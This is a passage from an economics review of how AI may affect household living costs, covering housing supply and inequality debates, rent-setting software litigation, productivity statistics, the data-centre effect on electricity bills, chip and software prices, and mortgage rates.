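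The income elasticity of 1.0 comes from Davis and Ortalo-Magné (2011), who found that the median renter spent about 24 percent of wages on rent in each of 50 metropolitan areas in 1980, 1990 and 2000. A constant share implies that spending on housing rises in step with income. Within any one area, however, richer renters spent a smaller share. Davis and Ortalo-Magné's explanation is that people choose a home based on what they expect to earn over time, and a single year's income is a noisy guide to that. This is reasonable, but it means the 1.0 rests on an interpretation of the data, since they did not follow households that got raises.

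Furth takes the income elasticity of two thirds from a 2016 paper by Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu. It implies that people spend a smaller share of their income on housing as they get richer, and Furth calls it the more optimistic figure.

The 0.81 comes from *U.S. Metropolitan House Price Dynamics*, by Oikarinen, Bourassa and colleagues, which estimated how house prices in 70 large metropolitan areas responded to each area's total income between 1980 and 2015. Furth correctly describes it as a link between income and prices. It already reflects how much builders respond, so it is closer to an output of the price formula than an input, and putting it into the formula as demand growth would count that response twice. The estimates vary widely around this average, from 0.05 in Fort Worth to 1.64 in Los Angeles. Detroit's was higher still, at 2.73, because its income and prices both fell. If total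 income grew 10 percent, real house prices would rise about 0.5 percent in Fort Worth and 16 percent in Los Angeles.

Total income can grow because income per person rises or because more people move in. AI would presumably raise income per person, and the San Francisco Fed's *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand* (2026) reports that this kind of growth is associated with higher house prices and almost no additional homes, while population growth is associated with more building. This suggests that builders may not respond much to an AI boom, which supports Furth's general worry.

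Furth's forecast that housing's share of income will rise is less certain. If incomes rise 10 percent in the city with a supply elasticity of 0.5, and the income elasticity is 1.0, prices rise 8.3 percent and the number of homes 4.2 percent. Spending on housing then rises about 12.5 percent, faster than income. If the income elasticity is two thirds, spending rises only about 8.3 percent and the share falls. Davis and Ortalo-Magné found constant shares, which would mean no change in the share. Furth calls his forecast speculation, which seems right.

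Helland and Tabarrok see nothing wrong with a future in which people spend most of their income on live music. Furth disagrees about how people will feel, arguing that people in 2040 or 2080 will be no more grateful for their wealth than people are now. The YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more building, grew up among fairly affluent people who couldn't get the homes they wanted. Furth expects housing to become an even clearer sign of who has been left behind.

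### Remote work, saturation and robots

Cowen raises the first objection to his own argument about rent. If AI makes it easier to live in Maine, some people will pay much less even though no individual rent falls. He gives this only a "maybe", and the pandemic suggests why. Louie and colleagues find that between 2019 and 2023, cities more exposed to remote work had larger increases in housing demand, house prices and building permits, whether or not standard measures class them as hard to build in. A programmer who leaves San Francisco can still save a lot of money, but people already living in Maine may have to compete for housing with newcomers earning San Francisco salaries. Jobs that people can do from anywhere are also among the jobs that AI can most easily do.

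Housing's share of spending could also fall if people eventually have enough housing. With an income elasticity of two thirds, a household whose income doubles wants about 59 percent more housing, so at unchanged prices housing would drop from a third of its spending to about 26 percent. So far there is little sign of a drop nationally. Davis and Ortalo-Magné found that housing and household utilities stayed at about 21 percent of US consumer spending from 1960 to 2006. For renters, a separate household survey showed an increase, from 20 percent in 1980 to 25 percent in 2005. Furth points out that a nice house now includes a home office and what a 1960s family would have seen as a small cinema. Even someone who wants no more rooms may want a shorter commute or a better school district, which builders can't supply by making houses bigger.

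Helland and Tabarrok acknowledge that robots are the most serious challenge to the Baumol argument, because the effect weakens as machines get better at replacing labour. They note that lawnmowers and dishwashers were once people rather than machines. But a machine helps less when the customer is paying for another person's time and attention, as with a massage or a doctor's visit.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) considers when machines could take over physical work. It starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people do without thinking, are much harder for computers than logic and mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work. With computing power growing about 22 percent a year, machines can do all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical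 work after about 92. Between those dates, workers keep half of all income, because Bara assumes that physical work accounts for half of output.

Plumbing could be automated much sooner than the 92-year estimate suggests. If computing power doubled every year, the same arithmetic would give about 27 years, and less if robots learned to move with less computation. In the near term, the sceptics have the stronger case. In *AI near term productivity increases* (2025), a reply to Cowen, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts larger effects on household budgets than Cowen does, but still expects AI to cut the cost of a house by only about 1 percent by 2030.

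Land would still be scarce even with capable robots, though they could ease the shortage by making it cheaper to build upwards or reach places farther out, if local rules allow either.

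## The case that ownership and market power decide who gains

Like landowners, a software company with no serious rival, a hospital chain or a large landlord can keep productivity gains. Several American think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly on the left, argue that living costs depend as much on who owns such businesses and whose pay rises as on how much the economy can produce.

If the tax firm from the earlier example has a million customers, saving $30 a return saves it $30 million. If rivals force it to pass on all of that, each customer gains $30. If it has no rivals and keeps its price at $200, the money goes to its owners, and with 10,000 equal owners each gets $3,000. If every customer owned an equal share of the firm, it wouldn't matter whether the gain came as a lower price or a dividend, but few firms are owned that way.

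The owners then spend some of the money on housing, which pushes up rents where homes are scarce. A household with no shares can therefore end up paying more in rent and as much as before for its tax return. Large raises for a small group of engineers would have the same effect on rents.

### Broken markets and broken incomes

*The Affordability Framework* (Chao and Konczal 2025), written for the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, divides the problem in a similar way. Its "broken markets" category covers dominant companies that limit supply, providers too small or scattered to meet demand, and sellers who hide or distort prices. The category also covers restrictive zoning, so Chao and Konczal don't reject the case for building more. They criticize the "abundance" movement, which wants to clear away rules that block supply, for not explaining why people's incomes fall short.

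"Broken incomes" covers recessions, inequality, and costs that arrive when people earn little, such as child care early in a career. Chao and Konczal report that median wages have risen 29 percent since 1979, while productivity has risen 83 percent. If wages had kept pace, they would be about 42 percent higher. Economists disagree about the size of this gap, which depends on whether pay includes benefits and which price index is used to adjust for inflation, but few think the typical worker's pay has kept up.

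Chao and Konczal estimate that corporate concentration costs $5,000 a year per household, or about 6 percent of average spending. Most of that reflects profits unrelated to AI, but it hints at where companies would keep savings from AI, since those that already charge well above cost are under less pressure to cut prices when their costs fall.

In a report on the Trump administration's policies, the Economic Policy Institute predicts that slower wage growth and cuts to public support will hurt families more than higher prices will. It argues that workers get raises largely because they can threaten to leave for a better job, and that high unemployment removes that threat. It estimates that American workers lost about 47 million years of work to excess unemployment between 2007 and 2017, and that this unemployment also held down pay for people who kept their jobs. The report isn't about AI,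 but the same mechanism would apply. If AI leaves accountants with fewer other firms to move to, their employers can keep more of what the software saves.

*The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), from the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, argues that many early uses of AI shift costs onto families while the benefits go to technology companies and large corporations. Its examples include voice-cloning scams, prices based on personal data, health insurance and electricity bills. The evidence doesn't fully support the argument. The $148 billion figure for scam losses in 2025 covers all internet scams and cybercrime, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of that AI caused. Scams would also be a problem in a perfectly competitive economy, so they don't show that market power decides who gains.

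### The claim that inequality drives the housing crisis

The most detailed version of the distributional argument is about housing, with little mention of AI. In *Inequality, not regulation, drives America's housing affordability crisis*, a working paper from the London School of Economics' International Inequalities Institute, Buchholz, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) argue that rents follow average income while many workers' pay does not.

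Suppose two workers each earn $50,000 and pay $15,000 in rent. One worker's pay rises to $90,000 and the other's stays the same, so the average rises to $70,000. If rents rise in step with the average while zoning rules stay the same, both workers now pay $21,000, which is 42 percent of the second worker's income.

Buchholz and colleagues compared incomes, wages and rents from 1980 to 2019, using census surveys and the government's income accounts. In the San Francisco area, average rent and average income both rose about 600 percent, while wages rose 475 percent for college graduates and 255 percent for other workers. Nationally, wages rose 317 percent for college graduates and 223 percent for other workers. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the period, so workers without degrees gained very little. Average rent also rose broadly in line with average income in Houston, which regulates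 land lightly, and in Cleveland, which lost population.

The San Francisco Fed found the same pattern in house prices, which grew almost exactly as fast as average income between 1975 and 2024. Median income kept up with house prices only until about 2000.

This evidence fits the inequality account but doesn't rule out a shortage. If builders could easily add homes, richer households would get bigger and better ones, and the rent on an ordinary apartment would stay close to the cost of providing it. That leaves open why rents rose above that level. Buchholz and colleagues argue that supply and prices have responded to demand in much the same way in cities with strict and lenient building rules, but other economists dispute this.

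### How long a building boom would take

Buchholz and colleagues then asked how long a building boom would need to last before a worker without a college education could afford the median one-bedroom apartment on 30 percent of pay. They used this formula:

**yearly fall in rent (%) = growth in the housing stock (%) × effect of supply on price + filtering rate (%)**

Buchholz and colleagues set growth in the housing stock at 1.5 percent a year, a rate only about a tenth of US areas reached between 2000 and 2020. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Boston grew about 0.7 percent a year. The effect of supply on price is the percentage by which rents fall when the stock grows 1 percent. The regional estimates they cite are all below 1, including about 0.2 for Germany, 0.55 to 0.89 for Auckland in New Zealand, and 0.85 for San Francisco, where a 6 percent fall in the rental stock raised rents 5.1 percent.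 The filtering rate represents how homes get cheaper as they age and pass to poorer tenants.

Buchholz and colleagues estimate that rents fall 4 percent a year in the best case, with a supply effect of 1 and filtering of 2.5 percent, and 0.6 percent a year in the worst case, with values of 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The table gives their results, based on rents and wages from 2015 to 2019, next to a column that doubles the affordable rent for two such workers sharing a home.

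| Area | Median one-bedroom rent | Affordable to one worker | Affordable to two workers | Years, best case | Years, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | $2,200 | $891 | $1,782 | 22 | 150 |
| San Francisco | $2,050 | $971 | $1,942 | 18 | 124 |
| New York | $1,731 | $875 | $1,750 | 17 | 113 |
| Los Angeles | $1,511 | $782 | $1,564 | 16 | 109 |
| Washington | $1,564 | $960 | $1,920 | 12 | 81 |
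| Boston | $1,500 | $1,043 | $2,086 | 9 | 60 |

Most of the fall in rents in the best case comes from ageing buildings. At San Francisco's actual building rate of 0.7 percent, the same formula predicts that rents would fall 3.2 percent a year and reach the target in 23 years, only about five years later than with the building boom. But San Francisco rents have risen for decades. The formula leaves out growth in population and income, which pushes rents up, so even the best case may be too optimistic.

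The simulation also holds wages constant, which makes the wait look longer. If the worker's pay grew 1 percent a year faster than in the simulation, and nothing else changed, the worst-case wait in San Francisco would fall from 124 years to about 47. Higher pay would also raise housing demand a little, but the result still supports the emphasis on incomes.

Buchholz and colleagues add that developers often hold land back when they expect higher prices later, and have no reason to keep building once returns fall below what they could earn elsewhere. They call the focus on deregulation a harmful distraction. They want policies that narrow income gaps and more public money for housing vouchers, tax credits for low-income housing, and community land trusts, in which a nonprofit keeps the land so that homes on it stay affordable.

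### Replies from the supply side

Ned Resnikoff, a housing researcher who favours more building, thinks the test is far too strict. In *There Is No Housing Affordability Without Building More Housing* (2026), he agrees that someone in Los Angeles earning $31,000 has a right to decent housing, but he doesn't accept that a city is unaffordable just because such workers tend to share cheaper apartments. The table partly supports him, since two of these workers could already afford the median one-bedroom in four of the six areas, though that doesn't help a single parent.

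He also questions simulating a building boom when real ones exist. Austin added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, an increase of 30 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *The Austin Experience* (2026). Its median rent fell from $1,546 in December 2021 to $1,296 in January 2026, while the national median hardly moved. Austin's decline was about 4 percent a year, as fast as the best case in the simulation, though the city was building at twice the simulated rate. Rent was also close to a record high in December 2021, so part of the drop may be the end of a spike.

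Developers build where they expect rents to rise, so new towers and rising rents appear together even if the towers hold rents down. Good studies therefore look for cases where the timing or location of a building was close to random. Vicki Been, a law professor at New York University, and her colleagues found few such studies in 2019 and called for more. In their second review, they concluded that new supply does improve affordability, as UCLA Housing Voice's *Responding to Supply Skepticism with Vicki Been* (2026) recounts.

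Another reply is that causation may run from rent to income. The Better Cities Project's *Inequality matters in housing—but supply still sets the price* argues that high housing costs push poorer households out, which raises the average income of those who remain. San Francisco's rents and incomes would then rise together partly because housing was scarce. This is a serious problem for comparisons of individual cities, but it matters much less for the national figures, because few people priced out of San Francisco leave the country.

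The economist Adam Guren thinks the open question is how separate the markets for expensive and cheap homes are. A new luxury tower frees up older apartments if the markets are closely connected, but otherwise does little for poorer tenants. His comments to The Washington Post are quoted in 48 Hills' *Finally, a media breakthrough of the pro-Yimby narrative* (2026), which is hostile to the supply-side argument. Some evidence points to a close connection. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that in the metropolitan areas that added the most homes, rents fell more for older, cheaper apartments than for better ones, according to the Metropolitan Abundance Project's *Adding More Homes Curbs Rent*. Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, warn that supply responds differently for each quality of home, so an estimate from one reform may not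 apply to another.

Some of the dispute is about public statements that go beyond the research. Michael Storper, one of the four researchers behind the LSE paper, told The Washington Post that "in America we haven't actually been underbuilding". Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) calculate in *America's Housing Supply Problem* that the country would have 15 million more homes if the stock had grown as fast after 2000 as it did in the two decades before. According to Hell Gate's *The Idea That Housing Supply Is Not Part of the Story Here*, Buchholz told a New York news site that "no amount of housing we build is going to make prices drop". In his own simulation, however, prices drop every year.

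The simulation is good evidence that private building alone won't soon house a low-wage worker living alone in San Francisco. It provides little evidence about what made the city expensive, because new building could lower costs slowly even if a housing shortage caused them. Resnikoff himself calls new supply necessary but not sufficient, and wants public investment as well.

### Rent-setting software

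In *Post-Neoliberal Housing Policy*, Serkin and Sitaraman accept that zoning holds back building in some places but also want antitrust and consumer rules for housing. Congress has moved a little in that direction with a July 2026 housing law that, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Road to Affordable Housing?*, will bar large institutional investors from buying single-family homes. But most of the antitrust attention has gone to software that recommends rents, the clearest case of an algorithm that may directly raise the price of a necessity.

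The best-known supplier is RealPage, a Texas company. Landlords gave it private data on their apartments, such as the rents in signed leases and how many units were empty. RealPage's software combined this with data from competing landlords and recommended a rent for each apartment, often daily.

Suppose a landlord rents out 100 apartments at $2,000 a month each, for a total of $200,000. If she alone raises the rent to $2,150, some tenants go elsewhere, she fills only 90 apartments, and her income falls to $193,500. If nearby landlords raise their rents too, she fills 95 and collects $204,250. The increase therefore raises her income only if the others do the same. Software that draws on rivals' private data could coordinate these increases without the landlords speaking to each other.

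The innocent explanation is that the software tracks demand better than building managers do. A manager who sets rents by habit will charge too little in a boom and leave apartments empty in a slump. A tool that raises rents in booms and cuts them in slumps would fill more apartments without any collusion. RealPage also stressed in its defence that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

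The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tested both explanations using data on rents and occupancy in apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and hand-collected records of which managers had adopted pricing software. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other buildings in the same market, as the innocent explanation predicts. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher, including in buildings without it. A model in which users of the same software act as a group also fitted the data better than one in which each landlord maximises its own profit, and it implied an extra $25 a month in rent per apartment.

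The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger cost in December 2024, about $70 a month for tenants in affected apartments and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Chao and Konczal also use $70. Both estimates depend on a model, because no one can observe what the same apartments would have rented for without the software. At $70 a month, the council's total implies about 4.5 million affected apartments, roughly a tenth of American rentals. An extra $840 a year is a lot for those tenants, but it can't explain much of the national rise in rents.

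The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, and the company settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and it requires a court-appointed monitor. RealPage may still train its models on such data once it is at least a year old. In a separate tenant lawsuit, about two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager.

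San Francisco became the first city to ban this kind of software in 2024, and New York became the first state in 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry. RealPage sued to block New York's ban in November 2025, arguing that the Constitution protects its recommendations as speech.

The Justice Department settlement may help separate the two explanations because it cuts off fresh data from competitors but still lets landlords use software that tracks demand. If RealPage's clients mainly gained from better forecasts, their rents should change little. If the software was helping them act together, their rents should fall compared with those of other landlords nearby.

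## Whether AI has raised productivity or changed household prices so far

National statistics show little sign yet of gains from AI. Optimists, sceptics and critics of market power mostly agree that there will be gains, but they disagree about where those gains will go. The costs of building AI are easier to see than the gains, because data centres compete with households for electricity, memory chips and borrowed money.

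### Productivity since 2022

US output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. The comparison comes from *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), a paper by University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Ten years at the faster pace would leave income per person 7 percent higher than ten years at the slower one. Such a decade would be good but not unusual, since productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004.

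In its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter productivity growth up to an annual rate of 4.9 percent, from a first estimate of 3.6 percent. Quarterly growth varies a lot. Growth over the full year was 2.4 percent, and it has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

AI probably did not start the acceleration. Productivity picked up when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy, and Syverson points out that Americans began changing jobs and founding businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI may be contributing by now, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge its contribution small so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper completed mostly in June. They find that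 firms and consumers are adopting AI quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all.

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson finds a relationship of this kind, but it is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, since its productivity improved a lot even though it uses little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is poor statistics. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), sorts industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the three groups' trends have changed little over time.

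Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but little of this gain has shown up in overall productivity. Suppose, for example, that a programmer spends 30 percent of her week writing code and AI halves that time. She saves 15 percent of her week, but if the code then waits for the same overworked reviewer, her firm ships nothing sooner. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that companies were telling Mary Daly, who runs the San Francisco Fed, that they hadn't seen productivity gains yet.

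Accounting conventions can also hide gains. When a firm pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, statisticians count the wages as a cost but do not count the better organisation as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from the unrecorded asset. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies the low phase could last more than a decade. The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak figures in 2026 as proof that AI doesn't work, but it is very hard to test while it is happening, because people can use it to explain away disappointing figures for years.

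Workers have received only part of the recent productivity growth, whatever its cause. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Compensation includes benefits and bonuses, which helps explain why it rose while average hourly pay fell behind prices. The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. At corporations outside finance, labour costs per unit of output fell 0.8 percent over the year and profits per unit rose 18.7 percent.

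The corporate figures are limited evidence of low pass-through because they cover a single year and include companies that profit from the AI boom itself by selling chips and computing power to everyone else.

### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel all published forecasts in 2024 of how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. They used the same formula:

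**productivity gain = share of work AI can affect × share of that work worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value**

The calculation includes labour's share because the saving applies only to what firms pay people. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
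| Part of it worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

AI changes 4.6 percent of all work (0.20 × 0.23) in Acemoglu's version and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's. None of these differences is extreme, but multiplied together they make the result about ten times as large.

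If households received the whole gain, Acemoglu's figure would be worth about $540 a year to the average household after a decade, and Aghion and Bunel's about $5,600. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 and published three scenarios for the six years to 2030, with gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

Acemoglu's 23 percent estimate now looks too low. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, so tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2024 may already be worth automating. The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so new products and faster science would add to the total. But Aghion and Bunel's forecast works out to about 0.7 percentage points a year, the size of the whole acceleration in productivity growth since 2022. It would match the record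 so far only if AI had caused all of that acceleration, which the timing makes unlikely.

### What economists expected in early 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the US economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their answers. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and robots do basic chores at home. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots outperform people at nearly all household and industrial work. They gave the remaining 39 percent to slower progress.

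The economists' median forecast is growth of about 2.5 percent a year to 2050, close to existing trends. In the rapid scenario it is 3.5 percent, which would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than 2.5 percent growth would. The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent growth in 2050. Even 7 percent is far below the 41 percent annual growth in purchasing power implied by Altman's thought experiment, in which pay holds steady while prices halve every two years.

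The rapid scenario is also worrying for people who live on wages. In it, the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050.

The economists said they were cautious because firms took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, chips and power are in short supply, and people still limit the pace of some work. They answered before AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. That would change their overall forecast only a little, because they expect one extra percentage point of growth even in that scenario.

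### Electricity bills

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. If a utility spends $500 million a year on power plants and lines and sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours, those costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre then buys another billion and the existing system can serve it, the average falls to 8.3 cents, and a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the US average, saves $15 a month. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year to serve the data centre, the average rises to 10.8 cents and the household pays $7.50 more a month. According to EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, new demand lowers prices when serving it costs less than the current average.

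Data centres seem to have lowered household electricity prices for most of the past decade. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), an EPRI study, estimates that growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut average residential prices by roughly 6 percent, or about $9 on a $150 monthly bill. Because developers may choose places where power is already cheap, the study uses a factor that attracted data centres but had no other link to today's electricity prices: the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable along those highways, and data centres need fast connections. States that gained data centres for this reason had lower prices.

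They warn that their data come from a period of modest building, and that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result. This has probably already happened in part of the country. PJM runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC. Besides buying power, it also pays plants to be available at peak hours, at a price set by auction. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), that price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. It has been above $320 since, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap.

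*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026), written for a policy lab at Rutgers University, reports that New Jersey households' electricity bills rose 17 to 20 percent when the first jump reached customers in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63 percent of the price increase to data centres. E3, an energy consultancy, attributes about half to demand growth of all kinds and the rest to rule changes, plant closures and other limits on supply.

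Data centres added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, or 9.7 percent of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). That is about $10 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, if its supplier passes on the cost in full. The estimate for June 2025 is similar. PJM's capacity costs added $16 to $20 to that month's bill, according to Consumers for Better Grid's campaign site, *Real Solutions Rising Bills*, and data centres' 63 percent share of that is $10 to $13.

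The $10 figure could be too low or too high. It leaves out any effect data centres have on transmission costs or on the price of power itself (Utility Dive, 2026). It also depends partly on forecast demand, so households are paying in part for data centres that are unfinished, some of which may never be built.

| Estimate | Place and period | Effect on a monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US, 2019–2024 | About $9 lower |
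| Garimella | 24 states, 2014–2024 | $2.09 higher near a data centre, none after controls |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026 | About $10 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas by 2030, modelled | $8 to $17 higher |

Garimella compared households in 22,834 ZIP codes and found that living near a data centre made almost no difference. This is compatible with the monitor's result. Everyone in PJM shares the capacity price, so a new data centre in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey without creating a gap between neighbouring ZIP codes. Garimella's data also end before the capacity price jumped.

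The Texas estimates come from *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which modelled 371 announced projects. In the main case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month for the same household. New gas plants near the data centres would reduce the monthly increase to $8, while exempting data centres from sharing transmission costs would raise it to $17. Developers often announce more projects than they build, so these estimates are a better guide to which policies matter than to future costs.

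Data centres therefore probably lowered bills slightly until 2024 and now raise them in PJM. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found PJM to be an exception, since growing demand usually goes with lower rates. An extra $10 a month is about 0.15 percent of the average household's spending, but it matters much more to a poor household with electric heating.

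### Phones, computers and software

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. Samsung and SK Hynix produce about 70 percent of the world's main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. New factories take years to build, so when AI companies bid more for the existing output, phone makers pay more or get less.

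Producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26 percent in the year to April 2026, the largest increase since records began in 1984, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). The increase has since reached consumers. The Kenan Institute mentions price increases announced by Apple and more expensive chips in cars.

Computers have become more expensive too. In February 2026, producer prices for computers and related equipment were 7.8 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest increase in records going back to 1995, according to O'Trakoun. Prices of gaming hardware, memory products and imported computers have also risen sharply, according to the investment firm PIMCO's *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories*.

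Expensive memory raises the prices of cheap phones by the largest percentage. If it adds $30 to the cost of making any phone and the manufacturer passes on all of it, the price of a $600 phone rises 5 percent and the price of a $200 phone rises 15 percent. Someone who replaces a phone every three years would pay an extra $10 a year. Unlike higher rents, this increase should be temporary, because chipmakers can build more factories.

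Software prices have also risen. The consumer price category for software and accessories usually falls about 5 percent a year, but it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). That is roughly 20 percent in four months. Some of the rise may be measurement error, as O'Trakoun explains. Statisticians do not adjust this category for quality, so if a company adds AI features and raises its subscription price, they count the whole increase as inflation.

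Goldman Sachs estimated in May that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation over the past year on the measure the Federal Reserve targets, and 0.1 points on the consumer price index, Fortune reports. Core measures exclude food and energy, so they leave out most of AI's effect on electricity prices. The estimates differ partly because software and computer equipment have larger weights in the Fed's measure. A household that spends $65,000 a year outside food and energy would pay about $65 to $195 more a year at these rates.

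### Mortgage payments

Companies that build data centres borrow money or use cash that they would otherwise have lent or returned to shareholders. When many of them want money at once and savings grow more slowly than that demand, interest rates rise until some other borrowers drop out, and home buyers are among the most likely to do so. AI could also push rates up if it adds to inflation and the Fed keeps its own rate higher in response.

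Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $200 billion on investment in 2024, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cites a projection of nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the US is about $5.5 trillion. It has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has fallen while data centre investment has risen. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the fall in housing investment has limited the pressure on interest rates. This is of little help to households, since part of the decline is in the building of new homes.

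As an illustration, the monthly payment on a $400,000, 30-year fixed mortgage is $2,398 at 6 percent and $2,528 at 6.5 percent. The difference is $130 a month, or about $1,560 a year, which is more than the electricity and phone effects combined. To keep the payment at $2,398 at the higher rate, the buyer would need to borrow about $20,600 less, so a half-point rise in rates would cancel out a 5 percent fall in the price of the home.

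Nobody has measured how much of today's mortgage rate is due to AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of a percentage point, it would add $26 a month to the payment on this loan, and only people who buy or refinance would pay it.

Fed officials disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair since May, expects AI to raise output and lower inflation, which would allow lower rates. Austan Goolsbee, who runs the Chicago Fed, worries more about early spending because, as the Kenan Institute explains, most people expect this boom, whereas the internet boom of the 1990s came as a surprise. Some of their colleagues add that faster growth would itself justify higher rates because investment would earn higher returns. In early December, investors expected an increase to a range of 4.00 to 4.25 percent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised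 sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026).

### Has AI made anything cheaper?

The best sign of an effect comes from *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, by Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP. It compares industries by how intensively they use AI. The bureau's summary, *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, reports that prices rose about 2 percent a year more slowly in the heavier users in 2022 and 2023. Labour and materials also added less to prices in those industries, as one would expect if AI were saving on both.

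Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI was the cause. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so firms had barely begun to use generative AI. Those years also included the worst inflation in four decades, with especially large price increases for energy, food and manufactured goods, so industries such as finance and software might have had smaller increases even without AI. The comparison also covers prices that businesses charge each other, and savings there may never reach households.

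David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, thought in April that most companies had probably not yet saved much from the newest AI models and were even less likely to have passed savings on to consumers, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*.

Some savings would not appear in the price index. If a household stops paying $200 for tax preparation and uses a free chatbot instead, the index may not change, because it tracks what preparers charge. Output is also hard to measure in services, where statisticians often estimate it by adjusting revenue for price changes. If an accountant cuts her fees by 10 percent for the same work and the price survey misses it, the figures will show a 10 percent drop in accounting output.

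Even a price cut that statisticians measure perfectly can be hard to notice when overall inflation is 3.7 percent and a war and tariffs are also moving prices. If AI lowered the price of office services by 10 percent over three years, and those services made up 5 percent of household budgets, this would reduce living costs by only about 0.17 percent a year.

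## Whether cheaper construction would make homes cheaper

Households spend far more on housing than on office services, and AI could lower the cost of building homes. The benefit to buyers and tenants would depend on construction's share of a home's price and on whether prices fall when construction costs do.

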